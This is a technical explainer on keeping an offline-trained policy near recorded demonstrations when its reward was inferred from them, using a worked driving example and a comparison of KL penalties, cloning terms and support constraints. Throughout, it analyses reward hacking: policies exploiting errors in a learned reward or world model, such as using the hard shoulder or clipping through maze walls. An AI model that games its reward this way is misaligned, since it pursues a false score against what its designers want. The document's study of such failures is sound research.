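# Keeping an optimized policy close to the demonstrations when its reward was learned from them

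## Why hold a policy near the demonstrations at all?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions that maximizes a numerical score, called the reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward that captures what people want, but people can record themselves doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning uses these recordings to infer a reward under which the recorded behavior makes sense, and a further stage of training then maximizes that reward. Because the reward is inferred from the recordings, it may mean very little in situations far from them, and maximizing it tends to carry the program into such situations. Designers therefore usually modify this training to keep the program close to the recorded behavior.

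### A driving log

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, used about 200,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds and is sampled ten times a second. The *state* describes the scene at each instant: the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, the fifteen nearest road users, nearby lanes and crosswalks, the traffic light, and the route ahead. The *action* is an acceleration and a steering angle, which Guillen-Perez inferred from how each car moved between one instant and the next. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. The *demonstrator* is the person or policy whose behavior was recorded.

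A reward function r(s, a) puts a number on taking action a in state s. The *return* of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. There is another way to write the same quantity, and much of the later argument depends on it. The *occupancy measure* ρ of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

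ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s) · π(a | s)

A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action. A driver who brakes late, for example, has a larger share in states with a short gap ahead. The policy's return is the average reward under this measure, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including one that nobody has written down.

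### Copying the driver, or inferring what the driver is after

The simplest use of the log is *behavior cloning*, which is supervised learning of the demonstrator's action from the state. It needs no reward, but small errors compound. A cloned policy drifts slightly, reaches a state that the log does not contain, does worse there, and drifts further. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) restates a result of Ross and colleagues: if the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the demonstrator could also label the states that the clone itself reaches, the bound would grow only as Hε. For a nine-second scene (90 steps) and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is roughly 8 mistakes and Hε is 0.09.

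In Guillen-Perez's simulations, the strongest cloned policy predicted recorded actions well but still failed over longer stretches. A policy trained on the same log, but with a reward and a deliberately pessimistic estimate of long-run value, succeeded 3.2 times as often on 1,000 unseen scenes and had a collision rate 7.4 times lower. This is decent evidence that a reward can add something copying lacks. But Guillen-Perez wrote that reward by hand, using terms for progress along the route, time to collision and comfort, so the experiment doesn't show how a reward inferred from the demonstrations would have done.

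The case for inferring one is practical. As *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) puts it, finding a reward that captures the incentives of real drivers is tedious, while recording drivers is easy. A standard method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, sets up a contest. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, give it in this form (a regularizing term on r left out):

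min over r of { max over π of ( E_π[r] + α·H(π) ) − E_demo[r] }

E_π[r] is the average reward over the occupancy measure of π, E_demo[r] is the same average for the demonstrator, and H(π) measures how random the policy is. The inner step finds the best policy under a candidate reward. The outer step adjusts the reward to make the demonstrator score as high as possible relative to that policy.

### Why many rewards fit the same driver

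More than one reward can explain the same demonstrations. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify the reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which behavior is best. For example, over four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) express the same incentives in different units. These ambiguities do little harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that someone who wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

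The remaining ambiguity does matter. Suppose every scene in the log shows free-flowing traffic, and nobody leaves the lane. One reward that fits the log perfectly counts progress and heavily penalizes driving on the hard shoulder. Another counts progress with no shoulder penalty, and it fits just as well because these drivers had no reason to use the shoulder. In a traffic jam, the first reward favors staying in the lane and the second favors driving on the shoulder. Amin and Singh show that watching the same agent in well-chosen further environments can settle such cases, but a fixed log doesn't provide any.

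A learned reward may not determine the right behavior even in the environment it was learned from. A theorem of Ng and Russell, restated by Amin and Singh, says that a reward fits an optimal demonstrator exactly when, in every state, no alternative action has a higher long-run value than the demonstrator's own. Checking this requires knowing where each alternative would have led, but the log records only where the chosen action led. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore weakens the definition of a compatible reward, so that training on one ensures the demonstrator's actions only in the states the demonstrator visits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also describes inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of how the demonstrator plans, and real drivers may not plan the way the model assumes.

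From here on, the *true reward* is the unobserved measure of what the designers want, and the *learned reward* is the function they infer from the fixed dataset and then optimize. *Exploitation* is a gain in learned reward that comes with a loss in true reward.

### What changes offline

Offline training uses only the recorded data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overestimate is usually corrected soon, because the policy tries the action that looks good and the poor result lowers the estimate. Offline, as Levine and colleagues explain, the policy cannot try the action, so the overestimate stays, and each round of training builds on the last one's errors. They illustrate this with an experiment by Kumar and colleagues on a simulated running robot. As offline training went on, the policy's actual return first rose and then fell sharply, and a larger dataset did not generally prevent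 the fall.

That robot's dataset contained the correct reward. When the reward is learned, training offline can also leave errors in the reward uncorrected. In the contest described above, the inner step normally runs the policy in the world. If the policy strays onto the hard shoulder, where the demonstrator never drove, the outer step lowers the reward there. Real trials therefore correct the reward as well as the policy. Offline, the designers have to simulate the straying with a model fitted to the same log, or go without the correction.

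### Three places for a false score to come from

If training produces a car that overtakes at speed on the hard shoulder, its high score could come from errors in one or more of three components.

The learned reward may be wrong on the shoulder, because nothing in the log determined its value there and a neural network still returns a number for every input. Yue and colleagues call this *reward extrapolation error*. They attribute it to the demonstrations' thin coverage and the networks' flexibility, and say that reward ambiguity makes it worse.

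Even if the learned reward is accurate, the estimate of long-run value may be wrong. Most algorithms train a function Q(s, a) to predict the return that follows from taking action a in state s. The training target is r(s, a) + γ·Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action that the policy being trained would take there. If the log has no example of a′ in that state, Q(s′, a′) is a guess. Training also steers the policy toward actions with high Q, which favors overestimated actions over underestimated ones, so the errors do not average out. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes the worst errors to actions outside the range of the recorded ones, where no data constrain Q at all.

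Some methods also fit a model of the environment and train the policy inside it. A model with no data on road shoulders may predict that a shoulder is smooth and empty. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions agents that teleport through the walls of a simulated maze because the learned model allows it.

Fixing one fault can leave another in place or even entrench it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that a person who judges two simulated maze runs by task success may prefer the one that clips through a wall, since it arrives sooner. The resulting reward then favors the simulation's error. Similarly, even a perfect Q-function for a bad reward predicts the wrong quantity. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that conservative value estimates do not by themselves make a learned reward safe, and that an offline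 rise in the modified return may reflect extrapolation by the reward model rather than better performance. To reduce that risk, *BiCQL-ML* (2025) builds conservative value estimates into the inference of the reward itself. This seems sensible for actions missing from the data, but it is harder to see how it would help with a reward that is wrong about common actions.

The faults do share a formal structure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes an existing definition of reward hacking, on which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and applies it to pairs of environment models. If a policy set contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it, two reward functions can avoid such disagreement only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks no policy above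 another. The paper derives a corresponding result for environment models. A neighborhood of a reference policy normally contains an open region, so holding a policy near the demonstrations cannot, in general, eliminate wrong rankings. It can limit how much harm a wrong ranking does, which the definition does not measure.

Most research on offline reinforcement learning bears on only two of these faults. Levine and colleagues define the dataset as a list of states, actions, next states and rewards, and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still uses that definition. This setup assumes the recorded reward is correct, so the faults it can have are in the value estimate and, where there is one, the environment model. The research is therefore good evidence about overestimated actions, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the reward itself was learned from the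 data.

### One constraint for all of them

In practice designers ask a single device, closeness to the data, to handle everything. The reasoning is easy to follow case by case. A policy that takes familiar actions rarely calls on Q, or on the environment model, where they are guessing, and it stays where the learned reward has some evidence behind it. Yue and colleagues, who do study a learned reward offline, prove a bound that covers the cases together. For true rewards between −1 and 1, and returns averaged onto the same scale, the demonstrator's return exceeds the policy's by at most

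C · (model error where the policy goes) + 2 · (distance from the recorded demonstrations) + 2 · (sampling error in the demonstrations)

with C = 2γ/(1 − γ). The distances are total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, and the middle term compares the policy's occupancy measure inside the learned model with that of the recorded demonstrations. The learned reward and Q appear nowhere in the bound. It holds however the training arrived at its policy, so it limits the damage whether a bad reward or a bad value estimate did the misleading.

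The bound is weak as a practical guarantee. With γ = 0.99, C is 198, so an average model error of 0.01 already contributes 1.98 to the bound on a gap that cannot exceed 2. The bound also shows that "near the data" can mean near the demonstrator or near the dataset as a whole, which are the same only if all the data comes from the demonstrator. Yue and colleagues add recordings of lower-quality behavior to the demonstrations. These recordings can improve the environment model and shrink the first term, but the middle term measures distance from the demonstrator alone.

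The general objective is to maximize the learned return minus a price for distance:

maximize over π:  J_learned(π) − β · D(π, π_ref)

D is a measure of distance, π_ref is the *reference policy*, and β ≥ 0 is the *regularization strength*, the weight on staying close. In Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, D compares the action probabilities of the optimized policy and π_ref, and one version subtracts the weighted distance from the reward at every step. Nobody has direct access to the demonstrator's probabilities, so π_ref is usually a clone fitted to the logged demonstrations. Other methods set a hard limit on D or forbid actions absent from the data.

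The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the learned reward. If that reward is multiplied by ten, a β of 1 has the same effect that 0.1 had before. Amin and Singh showed that optimal behavior alone cannot determine the scale, so an assumption in the inference method has to set it, such as the weight that maximum-entropy inference gives to randomness.

With β near zero, the policy simply maximizes the learned reward, and whichever error in that reward offers the largest false gain can determine what the car does. With β very large, the learned reward has no influence, so inferring it was wasted effort, and the result is the reference policy, with a clone's tendency to drift. A large β also ties the result to the quality of the data. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies dependence on a near-optimal data source as the approach's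 main limitation, and Levine and colleagues warn that every policy close to the recorded one may be much worse than the best policy the data could support.

Useful strengths lie between these extremes, and the exact value matters. Wu and colleagues found that the strength significantly affected performance across four simulated robots. They tried five values, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the value with the highest true return. A designer who had to infer the reward from a log can't choose this way, because they have no true return to compare.

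## How do cloning terms and divergence penalties work?

To use the objective "learned return minus β times a distance", a designer has to choose a measure of distance and decide where in training to subtract the penalty. Most of the methods below are *actor-critic* algorithms, which train two networks together. The critic is the Q-function from the previous section, and the actor is the policy. Each update moves the actor toward actions with high Q. The designer can put the distance penalty in the actor's update, the critic's, or both.

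### A cloning term in the policy update

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made about the smallest change that would get an existing algorithm to work offline. The algorithm, TD3, trains a policy that outputs a single action π(s) in each state, and it looks for the policy with the highest average Q(s, π(s)). They subtracted the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, and called the result TD3+BC:

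maximize over π:  average over recorded (s, a) of [ λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

Without the first term, this is behavior cloning. The first term moves the policy's action toward higher Q, while the cloning term pulls it back toward the recorded action a. If Q has a roughly constant slope g near a, the two terms balance at a + λg/2. The cloning term sets no hard limit on the distance from a, so a steeper slope moves the policy farther, whether or not the slope is accurate. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this compromise in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the best action is (0, 0) and the recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). Policies trained with three common kinds of cloning term all ended up in between.

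The weight λ needs care because the two terms have different units. With actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4 (for each component of the action), while Q can be of any size, depending on the reward. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over the data)

with α = 2.5 on every task. If someone multiplies the reward by ten, Q grows tenfold, λ shrinks tenfold, and the balance stays where it was.

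The weight α multiplies the value term, so it has the opposite effect to β, and a larger α means a policy farther from the data. Dividing the objective by λ gives the template's form, with β equal to 1/λ, or the average |Q| divided by α. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) instead puts α on the cloning term of the same algorithm, so there a larger α means a policy closer to the data.

Rescaling by the average |Q| corrects for a reward's units but not for its zero point, and the demonstrations determine neither. TD3+BC is therefore sensitive to the zero point. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every Q-value by 100. If the Q-values were around 100 before, λ halves, and the policy moves closer to the demonstrations for no good reason. A designer who runs TD3+BC on a learned reward should probably fix the reward's zero point first.

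Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on fifteen standard datasets from three simulated robots. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, its scores summed to 979, compared with 595 for plain cloning and 975 for the best competing algorithm, which took more than three times as long to train. Values of α between 2 and 3 gave nearly the same results, while 1 and 4 did worse on some tasks. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) searched extensively over α on image-based tasks and found no noticeable gain over the default of 2.5. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that an α of 0.2, which gives cloning over twelve times as much relative weight, worked better for two-handed manipulation. All these experiments used the true reward, so they test the cloning term only against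 errors in Q.

Squared distance also works poorly when demonstrators act differently in the same situation, because its average over the data is smallest at the mean of the recorded actions. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the term pulls the policy toward the middle, where nobody drove. A measure based on probabilities avoids this if the policy can represent two separate peaks.

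### What the KL penalty converges to

The usual choice is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference's, taken under the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) · log[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

The KL divergence is closely related to squared distance. For two bell curves of the same fixed width σ, it is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ².

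For a single decision, the best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from human preferences, includes a short derivation, and since it is pure algebra it holds equally for a car. The objective is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a)·r(a) − β · Σₐ π(a)·log[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

Since r(a) equals β·log exp(r(a)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

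J(π) = −β · Σₐ π(a)·log[ π(a) / ( π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z, and divide by it:

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,  where Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Substituting this gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is β·log Z, at π = π\*. The optimal policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(learned reward / β), then rescaled to sum to 1.

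*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and β controls how strongly that evidence counts. This interpretation makes it clear that the penalty treats the reward as equally reliable for rare and common actions.

Comparing two actions removes Z:

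π\*(a₁)/π\*(a₂) = [ π_ref(a₁)/π_ref(a₂) ] · exp( (r(a₁) − r(a₂)) / β )

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators. If two images are equally likely under the reference policy and the learned reward gives the worse one a higher score, the optimal policy generates the worse one more often at any β. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the ratio, so it has no effect here, though it does in TD3+BC. An action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward, but a cloned neural network rarely outputs an exact zero.

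A KL penalty with weight β discourages rare actions only weakly. A rare action needs a lead in learned reward of β·log 1000, or about 6.9β, to become as likely as an action that the reference takes a thousand times as often. If the reference takes the other action a million times as often, the required lead only doubles, to about 13.8β. A chi-squared penalty discourages rare actions much more strongly because it grows with the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm.

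### Three actions, worked through

Suppose a driver behind a slow truck can stay in the lane, overtake in the next lane, or overtake on the hard shoulder. The reference policy assigns these actions probabilities of 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001. The learned rewards are 0.5, 1 and 3, and the true rewards are 0.5, 1 and −2. The learned reward is correct for the two actions the demonstrators commonly took, but far too high for overtaking on the hard shoulder, which they almost never did.

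At β = 1, the three products of reference probability and exponentiated reward are 0.700·e^0.5 = 1.154, 0.299·e^1 = 0.813 and 0.001·e^3 = 0.020. They sum to Z = 1.987, and dividing by Z gives 0.581, 0.409 and 0.010. The other rows follow in the same way:

| β | Stay in lane | Overtake | Shoulder | KL | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.652 | 0.647 |
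| 2 | 0.644 | 0.353 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.685 | 0.669 |
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.409 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.730 | 0.679 |
| 0.5 | 0.421 | 0.489 | 0.089 | 0.428 | 0.968 | 0.521 |
| 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.883 | 5.794 | 2.753 | −1.664 |

Weakening the penalty helps until β reaches about 1. The policy overtakes more often, which earns more true reward than sitting behind the truck, and it still uses the shoulder too rarely to matter much. Below that, the true reward falls, returning to the reference policy's level by β ≈ 0.65. At β = 0.25, the car is on the shoulder 88% of the time.

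The learned reward rises in every row because, as 1/β increases, its expected value changes at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy, which can't be negative. The expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the *covariance* of the true and learned rewards under the current policy. While the policy is mostly choosing between staying and overtaking, the two rewards agree and the covariance is positive. Once the shoulder has about 1% of the probability, the disagreement there outweighs the agreement elsewhere, and the covariance turns negative. A designer can compute every column except the last, the true reward, and none of the others changes direction at β = 1.

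The collapse is also abrupt. The odds of the shoulder against ordinary overtaking are e^(2/β)/299. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 squares the exponential, from 55 to 2,981, so the odds rise from about 1 to 5 to about 10 to 1. Someone who tunes β by repeatedly halving it could go from a mildly harmful policy to a disastrous one in a single step.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The version above averages over the new policy's actions, and researchers call it *reverse* KL. *Forward* KL averages over the reference's actions:

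KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σₐ π_ref(a) · log[ π_ref(a) / π(a) ]

When the policy π outputs probabilities, ordinary cloning makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under π, which is the same as minimizing forward KL from the demonstrator to π. A KL penalty usually measures distance in the opposite direction.

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, gives the standard contrast between forward and reverse KL. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference does. Under reverse KL, an action the policy never takes adds nothing to the sum, but moving its probability to other actions does increase the divergence, so the paper overstates when it concludes that a policy can collapse onto one behavior "without penalty". If the reference stays in the lane with probability 0.7, a policy that always stays in the lane has a reverse KL of log(1/0.7),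 or 0.36. This penalty is finite, and it is close to zero for a policy that drops only the rare shoulder action.

For exploitation, theVIP quantity is how much the penalty grows when the policy *adds* probability to a rare action. Suppose the policy takes the shoulder half the time and divides the other half between the remaining actions in their original proportions. Reverse KL is then 2.76 and forward KL is 0.69. If the reference probability of the shoulder were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, reverse KL would rise to 6.2, while forward KL would still be 0.69. Forward KL hardly depends on how rare the new behavior is, because nearly all of it comes from the familiar actions losing half their probability.

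This changes the best policy a good deal. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that the best policies under the two penalties have different forms. With forward KL, the best policy is β·π_ref(a)/(c − r(a)), where c is a constant larger than every reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. In the driving example at β = 1, this gives the shoulder a probability of 0.57 and an expected true reward of −0.85. With reverse KL at the same β, the probability was 0.010 and the expected true reward was 0.679. The same β doesn't keep the policy equally close under both penalties, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, but even at β = 2 forward KL puts 15% of the probability on the shoulder.

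*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) writes out the gradients that each divergence produces during training. The forward KL gradient for an action is the policy's probability minus the reference's, so its size never exceeds 1. The reverse KL gradient is the policy's probability times the amount by which that action's log-ratio exceeds the average log-ratio. It grows as the policy makes a rarer action common, and it vanishes for an action the policy has stopped taking. The paper also notes that the usual labels, "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse, describe what happens when the policy is too simple to match the reference. In the three-action example, the policy can take any form, and the reverse KL optimum never drops an action entirely.

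Two experiments on language models favored reverse KL. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL gave steadier training but lower final performance, though its penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the latest samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random. Both experiments trained online, and neither tested a reward learned from demonstrations. The arithmetic above is a better argument than either result for using reverse KL to keep a policy away from rare actions with inflated rewards.

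### Copying some demonstrations more than others

The exponential formula also leads to a method with no explicit penalty. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, begin with a hard limit: maximize the improvement over the policy that collected the data, while keeping the average KL divergence from it below a threshold. The solution has the same form as before,

π\*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp( A(s, a)/β )

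where μ is the data-collecting policy and A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the return that followed the action minus the average return from that state. They then fit a neural network to π\* by minimizing the forward KL divergence from π\* to the network. Because μ's actions are already in the data, the fit reduces to behavior cloning in which each recorded action has weight exp(A/β). Good actions count for more and bad ones for less, and nobody ever has to estimate μ.

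The policy trains only on recorded actions, so training never evaluates the critic on an unrecorded one. With a learned reward, the designer can score each recorded step, add up the scores along each recording, and compute the advantages from these sums. The reward network then needs to be accurate only on state-action pairs in the log. This is an improvement over methods that search for high-scoring actions, but it doesn't help if the network is wrong about a pair that is in the log. In the driving example, one decision in a thousand is on the shoulder. At β = 0.25, that decision has a weight of about 12,000, compared with 4 for ordinary overtaking, and the weighted clone reproduces the bottom row of the table.

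Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones made training unstable. The cap can also limit exploitation. With a maximum weight of 20, the shoulder would have a probability of about 0.012 instead of 0.883. The method matched or beat the policy that had produced the data on static datasets from simulated robots, each with a million recorded steps and their true rewards.

### Many steps, and a penalty inside the value function

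A real drive involves a long sequence of decisions, and one way to extend the formula to it is to apply the formula to whole trajectories, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does. The best distribution over trajectories is then the reference's distribution times exp(total reward / β), normalized. This works for text generation because the model chooses every word. On a road, it would also raise the probability of lucky events that no policy can bring about, such as other drivers happening to move aside. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) keeps the environment's probabilities fixed, so they cancel in the log-ratio, leaving the reward minus a KL penalty at every step.

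The optimum at each step then looks like the one-step formula with Q in place of r:

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V(s′) over next states),  with V(s) = β·log Z(s)

V(s) is the maximum from the earlier derivation, β·log Z, used here as the value of arriving in state s. It equals the expected return from that state on, minus the expected future penalties. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) simplifies this by using the Q-function of the reference policy, which values each action as if the reference policy chose all later actions. Advantage-weighted regression similarly values actions under the policy that collected the data.

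Actor-critic methods offer the choice between the two updates mentioned at the start. Wu and colleagues built a common framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), to compare them. With *policy regularization*, only the actor's update includes the penalty, and the critic predicts ordinary learned return. With a *value penalty*, the critic's training target also includes it:

target for Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − β·D(π(·|s′), π_ref(·|s′)) ]

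TD3+BC is an example of policy regularization. If the log records actions in sequence, neither policy regularization nor a critic penalty strictly needs a cloned policy. For example, *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the critic's penalty as a distance between the policy's next action and the recorded next action.

Policy regularization and a value penalty have different effects when an action leads to a state where the policy will later deviate from the reference. Suppose the driver must choose between following the truck, which leads to the three-action decision above, and taking an exit whose learned and true rewards are both 2. The reference takes each half the time, β is 0.25, and there is no discounting. With policy regularization, the critic's value for following the truck is 2.75, the expected learned reward in the last row of the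 table, and the policy follows the truck by odds of 20 to 1. With a value penalty, the critic also subtracts the penalty for the later deviation, 0.25 × 5.794, which leaves 1.30, and the policy takes the exit by odds of 16 to 1. Both policies would use the shoulder equally often once behind the truck, but the value penalty makes the policy much less likely to follow the truck in the first place.

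In Wu and colleagues' experiments the advantage was smaller. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. KL and three alternative distances performed similarly once the strength was tuned. *FOCAL* (2020) trained one policy offline for several related tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot, the value penalty usually had to be extremely strong before training converged, and the accumulated penalties then drove Q to huge negative values. With policy regularization, Q stayed close to the real returns. But *BRAC+* (2021) proves that Q-values can still diverge under a behavior-regularized policy update, and adds a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this. All three studies used known rewards.

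A given β also protects less over a long horizon. If the three-action decision came up independently at each of the 90 steps in a nine-second scene, the reference policy would use the shoulder at least once in 9% of scenes. The policy at β = 1, which had the highest true reward in the table, would do so in 60%. If a single use can cause a crash that ends the scene, the β that looks best for one decision is far too weak for the whole scene.

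A policy may also incur the penalty once and then collect a small false reward for many steps. Suppose that moving onto the shoulder has a reference probability of 0.001, that the reference policy tends to stay there once it arrives, and that the learned reward is 0.1 too high at every step on the shoulder. With γ = 0.99, the false reward adds up to 10. The KL penalty for the move is about 6.9β, and staying adds no more because the reference policy would also stay. The move is therefore worthwhile for any β below about 1.45.

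## What does a support constraint permit that a penalty discourages?

Under a KL penalty, the cost of an action depends on how much more often the policy takes it than the reference policy does. A support constraint ignores frequency, apart from a minimum. In each state s, the policy may take any action in the set

{ a : π_ref(a|s) > ε }

and no others, where ε is a small threshold. Within that set, it simply takes the action with the highest Q.

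In the example of the driver behind a slow truck, the reference probabilities of staying, overtaking and using the shoulder were 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 rules out the shoulder, so the policy always overtakes and earns a true reward of 1. The best KL-penalized policy in the earlier table earned 0.679. A threshold below 0.001 permits the shoulder, which has the highest learned reward, so the policy always uses it and earns −2.

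No KL penalty, however weak, makes the policy always overtake. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for cloning terms. If the recorded action isn't the best one, any finite weight on Q leaves the trained policy strictly worse than the best policy. A support constraint loses value only through the actions it excludes. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) bounds this loss. If the exclusions lower the optimal Q-values by at most δ in one update, they lower the final Q-values by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99.

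### Working out what the data contain

With three discrete actions, a designer can find the support by counting how often the demonstrators chose each one. Steering angles almost never repeat exactly, so the designer has to estimate which ones the demonstrators might have chosen.

BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, uses a generative model trained to imitate the recorded actions. In each state the model produces a batch of candidates, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q. The policy can choose a rare action only if it appears in the batch, so the number of candidates acts as an implicit threshold. Without the adjustment, the shoulder appears among 10 candidates 1% of the time, and the policy's expected true reward is 0.956. With 100 candidates the figures are 10% and 0.714, and with 1,000 they are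 63% and −0.897.

BEAR, by Kumar and colleagues, instead limits a kernel distance called maximum mean discrepancy. This distance compares two sets of sampled actions, and it is small when actions from different sets are about as similar, on average, as actions from the same set. With unlimited samples and the usual kernels, it reaches zero only if the two distributions are identical, including in how often each action occurs, so it doesn't strictly measure support. BEAR relies on an empirical finding that the distance roughly tracks support when there are few samples, and Wu and colleagues criticize BEAR for depending so heavily on this finding.

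Their own method, SPOT, estimates the density of recorded actions with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that models a distribution through hidden random variables. Enforcing a minimum density in every state is impractical because there may be infinitely many states. SPOT therefore constrains the average log-density and turns that constraint into a penalty:

maximize over π:  average over recorded s of [ Q(s, π(s)) + λ·log π_ref(π(s)|s) ]

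Averaging weakens the constraint considerably. Suppose the average must be at least log 0.01, or −4.6, and the three-action decision comes up in many states. A policy that uses the shoulder in half of them and stays in the lane in the other half averages −3.6, which satisfies the constraint.

The penalty also makes the policy depend again on how common each action is in the data. SPOT's policy picks the action with the highest sum of Q and λ·log π_ref. In the example, that means staying in the lane if λ is above 0.59, overtaking if λ is between 0.35 and 0.59, and using the shoulder if λ is below 0.35. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem on a small grid where an agent moves right or down along a zigzag path. The policy that collected the data took the correct step less and less often as it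 approached the goal, and a KL-penalized policy did the same. SPOT performed well where the correct step was common but failed where it was rare.

Gao and colleagues' method, OSC (only support constraint), replaces SPOT's penalty with a fixed bonus for any action whose log-density is above a threshold. Once the bonus was large enough, its exact size hardly affected performance, but the threshold mattered a good deal. A loose threshold admitted actions with badly estimated Q-values, and a strict one could exclude the best actions. OSC therefore replaces one hard-to-choose setting, β, with another. For continuous actions, the threshold also depends on the units, since recording steering in degrees instead of radians divides every density by about 57.

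Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, needs no density model because it learns values only from recorded actions. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same central step, called expectile regression. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions by minimizing a lopsided squared error:

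τ·(Q − V)² if Q is at least V,  and  (1 − τ)·(Q − V)² otherwise

The training target for Q is then r + γ·V(s′). With τ = 0.5, V is the average over recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among them. In practice, τ is below 1, so V still depends somewhat on how often each action was recorded. In the three-action example, V is 0.90 at τ = 0.9, 0.995 at τ = 0.99 and 1.82 at τ = 0.999, so the shoulder's false reward barely affects V until τ is extremely close to 1. IQL then trains its policy by weighted cloning, like advantage-weighted regression, and weights that rise steeply with advantage can still favor the shoulder.

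### Data that vary more in some states than in others

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light. Some merge onto a highway quickly and safely, while others hesitate or cut in dangerously. A good policy should copy the drivers closely at the light and selectively at the merge, but a penalty with one strength can't easily do both. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, make this the main argument for support constraints. They call such data *heteroskedastic*, the statistical term for uneven variability.

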